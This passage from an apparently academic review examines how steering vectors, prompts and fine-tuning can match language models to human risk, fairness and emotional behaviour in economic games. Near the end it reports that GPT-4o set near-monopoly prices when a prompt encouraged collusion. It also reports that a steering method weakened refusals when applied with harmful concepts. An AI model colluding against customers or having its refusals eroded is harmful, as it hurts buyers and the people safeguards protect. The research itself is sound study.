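Fan and colleagues ran the search on Llama-3.3-70B, using targets they chose themselves rather than measurements of people. Each target was the prize, in tokens, at which the model should switch from the sure 50 tokens to the gamble. They first tried widely spaced values of c, then repeatedly halved the most promising interval. Suppose the target is 150, and the model switches at 140 with c = −1 and at 170 with c = −2. The next value to try is −1.5. If the model then switches at 156, the answer lies between −1 and −1.5, and the search continues until the switching point is within a set tolerance of the target.

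The search worked for switching points from about 30 to 200 tokens, with a mean error of about 2. But it stops only when the model is close to the target, so the error is small partly because of the stopping rule. Running the lottery again with the same coefficients and new random seeds would give a fairer estimate of the error.

The coefficients may also fail to carry over when the same model is run differently. Without steering, Llama switched at about 125 tokens in the main experiment but at about 100 in the one that compared prompting methods, a gap more than ten times the calibration error. The model was mildly risk-averse in one experiment (r = 0.24, where r is the degree of risk aversion) and risk-neutral in the other. Fan and colleagues used different software and a different answer format in the two experiments.

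The switching points cover only part of the human range. In Holt and Laury's task, someone who makes six safe choices has an r between 0.41 and 0.68, which corresponds to a switching point between about 162 and 436 tokens. An upper limit of 200 includes only the less cautious of these people. At the lower end, no risk attitude justifies a switching point of 50 or less.

For the ultimatum game, Fan and colleagues set target acceptance thresholds between 30 and 60 tokens out of 100, which are probably too high for a typical person. Cook and colleagues and Lu and colleagues cite estimates of people's envy parameter α that range from 0.16 to 0.49. The smallest share that a responder accepts is α/(1 + 2α), so these estimates imply thresholds of about 12 to 25 tokens.

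Holt and Laury's task would be a good test of the lottery coefficients. A switching point of 200 implies r = 0.5, and an agent with that r makes six safe choices before changing to the riskier lottery. If the steered model made four or nine safe choices, c would have set the model's switching point in one lottery without setting its risk attitude.

Fan and colleagues report a transfer test for creativity, but none for risk or altruism. They trained a probe on answers about unusual uses for a brick, then used it to steer answers about a stapler, a paperclip and a bowl. For all three, creativity scores rose with the target by about as much as they did for the brick. They fell short of the highest targets, so the transfer was useful but imprecise.

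### Prompts and worked examples

Prompting is an alternative to a steering vector, but small changes in wording can have abrupt effects. Fan and colleagues found that a "barely risky" persona had no effect on the lottery, while a "slightly risky" one made the model take even dominated gambles. Steering with sparse features changed choices more gradually, in this lottery and in Chen and colleagues' investment questions.

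The comparison is somewhat biased toward steering, because researchers can try many values of c but only a few phrases were tested. Another wording might have produced a switching point of 90. A prompt could also tell the model to gamble when the prize exceeds 150. Lu and colleagues object that such detailed instructions put the decision rule in the prompt, so the prompt would have to be rewritten for every new game.

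Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the question, is less explicit. Fan and colleagues gave the model six examples with written reasoning and varied how many ended in the risky choice, from zero to six. The test used different prizes from the examples. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens. But in the ultimatum game, the acceptance threshold fell steadily from about 40 tokens when every example rejected the offer to about 10 when every example accepted it.

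One possible explanation is that written reasoning leads the model to calculate expected values. The gamble's expected value exceeds the sure amount when the prize is above 100, whatever choices the examples show. The ultimatum game has no comparable calculation that overrides the examples. But this doesn't explain why the model became more cautious, with a switching point of about 140, when asked to reason step by step without examples.

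The better method for matching a model to human behavior therefore depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, worked examples moved the threshold through the range that the human estimates imply, 12 to 25, and the probe's targets did not include that range. In the lottery, only steering gave graded control.

### Control vectors across games

Cook and colleagues compared steering with two kinds of prompt in the dictator game. They built a control vector from pairs of prompts, one calling the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other calling it "a fair and equitable agent." Every pair used the currency-trader version of the game, in which most models kept nearly everything.

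The vector changed offers only slightly in the currency-trader version itself, but considerably in the ordinary dictator game, where positive coefficients moved offers toward zero and negative ones moved them toward an equal split. Even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, moved toward equal splits at extreme coefficients. This is some evidence that the vector transfers between two wordings of the same payoffs. Because the effect differs in size, a coefficient calibrated in one version would produce the wrong offers in the other.

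Masking the game also shifted offers strongly, but Cook and colleagues found the masks by trial and error and could not use them to set offers at a precise level. Detailed personas mostly had little effect. Of these methods, only the control vector had an adjustable strength, but they did not use it to try to match human offers.

Steering worked less well in the job-search task, where a model decides whether to accept a wage or wait for a better one. Cook and colleagues built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, because waiting also carries the risk that the game ends. Both vectors had inconsistent effects across models. With the risk vector, they could move Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range, but only up to about 0.85, which is still less patient than they would expect people to be. Gemma 3 did not respond at any coefficient, although its unsteered patience was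 closer to the human level.

They suggest that some preferences may be spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture. Noise could also contribute, since the estimated discount factors varied a lot even for the same model and prompt.

### Training a preference into the model

Fine-tuning permanently changes a model's parameters, so the model needs no steering vector or special prompt when it makes a decision. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to follow a chosen utility function, using a sequential prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees whether the first has cooperated. For 400 sets of payoffs, they calculated the best strategy under the utility function, wrote out the reasoning that leads to it, and trained GPT-4o on these worked answers.

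One version of the model, the "rational" agent, cares only about its own payoff. The other, the "moral" agent, gives half the weight to its own payoff and half to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. The parameter κ measures this second weight, called Kantian morality. Both agents then played several games, and their choices were used to estimate κ together with envy (α), guilt (β) and the amount of noise in the choices (λ).

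| | α | β | κ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Rational agent, intended | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rational agent, estimated | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Moral agent, intended | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Moral agent, estimated | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

Fine-tuning moved the moral agent's κ most of the way to its target, but left the agent with a large β that was not in the training data. The rational agent's β missed its target and happened to be almost exactly the human value of 0.24.

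However, its choices were very different from people's. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always cooperated when it moved first and never when it moved second. People cooperated about 30% of the time as first movers and 31% as second movers after the other player had cooperated. Two agents with the same β can therefore behave very differently.

The rational agent also failed to act in its own interest in the games it was not trained on. In the trust game, it returned money 55% of the time, compared with 33% for people, even though keeping the money paid more. In the ultimatum game, it never accepted 15 points out of 100, although rejecting the offer left it with only 10. It probably learned rules for the prisoner's dilemma more than a general aim of maximising its payoff. Lu and colleagues acknowledge inconsistencies between the agents' beliefs and actions, and suggest that the way the training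 examples were selected may have caused some of these inconsistencies.

Simple persona prompts did no better. Lu and colleagues described the same two characters to GPT-4o in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and it cooperated at high rates when playing either character.

The method targeted theoretical types, but it could be adapted to people by generating the training answers from the human parameters. The answers would also need to include the noise in human choices, because always training on the best answer would make the model more consistent than the people it is meant to represent. When the utilities of two strategies differ by 5, the human λ implies choosing the better one 67% of the time, while GPT-4o's implies 94%.

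A more direct option is to train on human choices. Lu and colleagues contrast their work with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on a large collection of behavioural data to predict what people do in many tasks. This avoids assuming a utility function, but it gives no single parameter to adjust.

### Steering emotions

People's choices also change with their mood, so a simulation might need agents that are angry or afraid. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters toward anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. They trained small changes to the attention matrices rather than adding a fixed vector. These matrices control how a model combines information from different tokens, so the same changes can have different effects on different prompts.

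The models played as the dictator and in both roles of the ultimatum game, which makes 15 combinations of emotion and role. Jafari and colleagues checked whether each choice moved in the direction that an earlier study reported for people. A model got two points for the right direction, one for an ambiguous change and none for the wrong direction, for a maximum score of 30.

The steering method scored between 15 and 22 and beat the earlier study's emotion prompts on five of the six models. But a model that moved in a random direction every time would score 15 on average and 22 or more about 6% of the time, so one such score among six models would be unsurprising. The results are weak evidence that the steered models respond to emotions as people do.

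The score also ignores the size of each change. If anger raises human gifts by $2 and a model's by $40, the model still gets a full score. In matching a human profile, size matters as much as direction. It would also be worth checking that a steered model's choices remain coherent, as Tak and colleagues did for unsteered models. An angry responder may reject more offers but should still prefer a large offer to a small one.

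### Matching an average and matching a profile

Very different groups of players could produce the human average of 28% in the dictator game. With $100 to split, the average gift is $28 if every player gives $28, but also if 44% give nothing and 56% give half (0.56 × $50 = $28).

Neither group resembles people. In the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave an intermediate amount, so at least that share of the all-or-half givers would have to change their gifts to match the human distribution.

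The difference matters when a researcher measures anything other than the average. For example, 44% of recipients get less than $20 in the group of all-or-half givers, but none do in the group where everyone gives $28.

Steering could easily produce the first group. If unsteered Llama gives either half or nothing, it gives half about 93% of the time. Lowering the log-odds of giving half by about 2.3 would reduce this to 56%. The average would then match the human average exactly, but no simulated player would give $10 or $20.

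Matching average parameters can also fail to reproduce average behavior. The human estimates of guilt (β) that Cook and colleagues and Lu and colleagues cite are all below 0.5, the threshold for giving in the linear Fehr–Schmidt formula. A model with the average person's β would therefore give nothing, even though people give 28% on average. Their gifts come largely from people whose β is well above average and from motives the linear formula omits.

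A researcher could reproduce the distribution by giving each simulated person a separate coefficient. Suppose a third of a population has r = 0, a third has r = 0.24 and a third has r = 0.5. In Fan and colleagues' lottery, these groups start gambling at prizes of 100, 125 and 200, for an average switching point of about 142. Two-thirds of the population gamble at a prize of 130 and also at 190, but a single agent that switches at 142 refuses at 130 and accepts at 190. Using all three coefficients would reproduce the share of people who gamble at every prize.

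Fan and colleagues' 40 agents do not form a population in this sense, because they differ only in their random seeds. A group of noisy agents can have the same average curve as a group of people with different risk attitudes, but repeating a gamble can distinguish them, because a person who refuses it out of caution will usually refuse it again, whereas a noisy agent may accept it the next time. Ma's vectors for gender and age were an attempt to represent different people, but they had no clear effect on the gap in giving between personas.

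A profile also includes how people respond to incentives. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people in six trust games. The share of people who invested ranged from 18% to 62% depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o invested at least 94% of the time in every game. Lowering GPT-4o's log-odds of investing by the same amount in all six games could bring its average down to the human average of 44%, but its investment rate would still hardly vary with the payoffs. It would invest far more often than people in the least attractive game and less often than people in the most attractive one.

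GPT-4o's expectations of others also differed more from its own behaviour than people's did. On average, 44% of people invested, and they expected 42% of others to do so. GPT-4o invested 97% of the time but expected only 59% of others to invest. Making it invest less often would not necessarily correct its expectations, especially if models represent the two separately, as Sun and Zhang concluded for Qwen.

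Matching several human traits at once also requires matching the correlations between them. A researcher could give each simulated person a different coefficient on Leng and Nguyen's risk axis and match the human distribution of risk attitudes, but the more risk-tolerant people might also be more patient, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Adding a second coefficient for patience might correct this, but the researcher would have to calibrate the two together because each could affect both traits.

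### The fourfold pattern

People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and to seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. This fourfold pattern explains why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

Distorted probabilities are enough to produce it. Suppose someone treats a 5% chance as if it were 13%, treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%, and otherwise just compares amounts of money. The four gambles that Zhu and colleagues gave Gemma then look like this:

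| Gamble | Value with distorted odds | Sure alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | Sure amount |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $13 | $5 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | −$2,400 | −$3,000 | Gamble |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$13 | −$5 | Sure amount |

No single value of r produces even the first two choices. Taking the sure $3,000 requires an r above 0.22, while preferring a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $5 requires a negative r.

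A vector that makes a model more willing to gamble in every choice cannot create the pattern either, because that requires increasing gambling in two of the four choices and decreasing it in the other two. It can also destroy an existing pattern. Suppose a model gambles 27% of the time in the first and fourth rows and 73% of the time in the second and third (log-odds of −1 and 1). Adding 2 to the log-odds raises these rates to 73% and 95%, so the model now usually gambles in all four cases.

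Zhu and colleagues' steerability score, which averages the change in gambling over all four choices, would even have rejected a vector that reproduced the human pattern. If a vector raised the probability of gambling by 0.6 in the second and third rows and lowered it by 0.6 in the other two, the score would be

S = ¼ · (−0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6) = 0

A more suitable score would count a change as positive only when it moved toward the usual human choice.

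One vector could still work if it changed how the model weighs probabilities instead of its overall tendency to gamble. Strengthening the vector should make the model choose both the lottery ticket and the insurance more often. Alternatively, the coefficient c could depend on the prompt, positive for likely losses and negative for likely gains. But the researcher would then be supplying the pattern, and the model's choices would be evidence only of how well the rule works.

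### Which people to match, and for what purpose

There is no single human profile to aim for. Cook and colleagues cite estimates of 0.42 and 0.49 for the two inequality parameters, while Lu and colleagues' comparison uses 0.16 and 0.24. The second pair comes from 112 participants and a formula that also includes Kantian morality, so the two pairs are not strictly comparable. Still, a model could look close to human by the first pair and far too averse to inequality by the second.

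People's choices also depend on the conditions of the experiment. They give less to more distant recipients, and Holt and Laury's subjects became much more cautious when large prizes were real. A simulation of households choosing pensions would need data from similar households facing similar stakes. An average from student volunteers playing for small sums might be a poor substitute.

Starting points also differ between models. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o cooperated far more than people, while OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models, hardly cooperated. The reasoning models accepted ultimatum offers, as a self-interested player should. To match human behavior, a researcher would have to make GPT-4o more selfish and the reasoning models more generous.

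Matching people makes most sense in a simulation, where the aim is to predict what they will do. The simulated players should include stingy and inconsistent ones, and they should misjudge small probabilities as people do. Otherwise, a simulated trial of an insurance product or a savings scheme could give the wrong answer.

Copying typical human risk attitudes would make an assistant a worse adviser. If it overweighted a 5% chance, as people often do, it would recommend too many long-shot bets, such as lottery tickets. An average risk attitude would not suit most users either, because the advice would be too bold for some and too cautious for others. The assistant would do better to find out the client's own attitude to risk and base its calculations on that, which would also let the client check the reasoning.

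Several of Cook and colleagues' models advised Player A to offer almost nothing. This fails as a simulation of human giving but is correct advice for a client who wants as many points as possible. An assistant that gave away 28% of its client's money because people do so on average would serve neither the client nor any clear moral principle.

Agents that act in markets also affect people who did not choose them. Lu and colleagues had their agents set prices in a market with two sellers. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to monopoly level, the rational agent set lower prices, and the moral agent set the lowest. Customers would have preferred the moral agent, whether or not its preferences resembled those of any human. A developer who chooses such an agent's preferences is therefore deciding partly on the customers' behalf, and human behaviour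 in laboratory games does not settle what the developer should choose.

Any adjustment may also change behaviour outside the games. Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning made GPT-4o more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Jafari and colleagues found that their steering method could weaken refusals in some contexts when they applied it with harmful concepts. A developer who adjusts an assistant's attitude to risk or giving would therefore need to repeat its safety tests, even if the adjustment seemed unrelated to safety.
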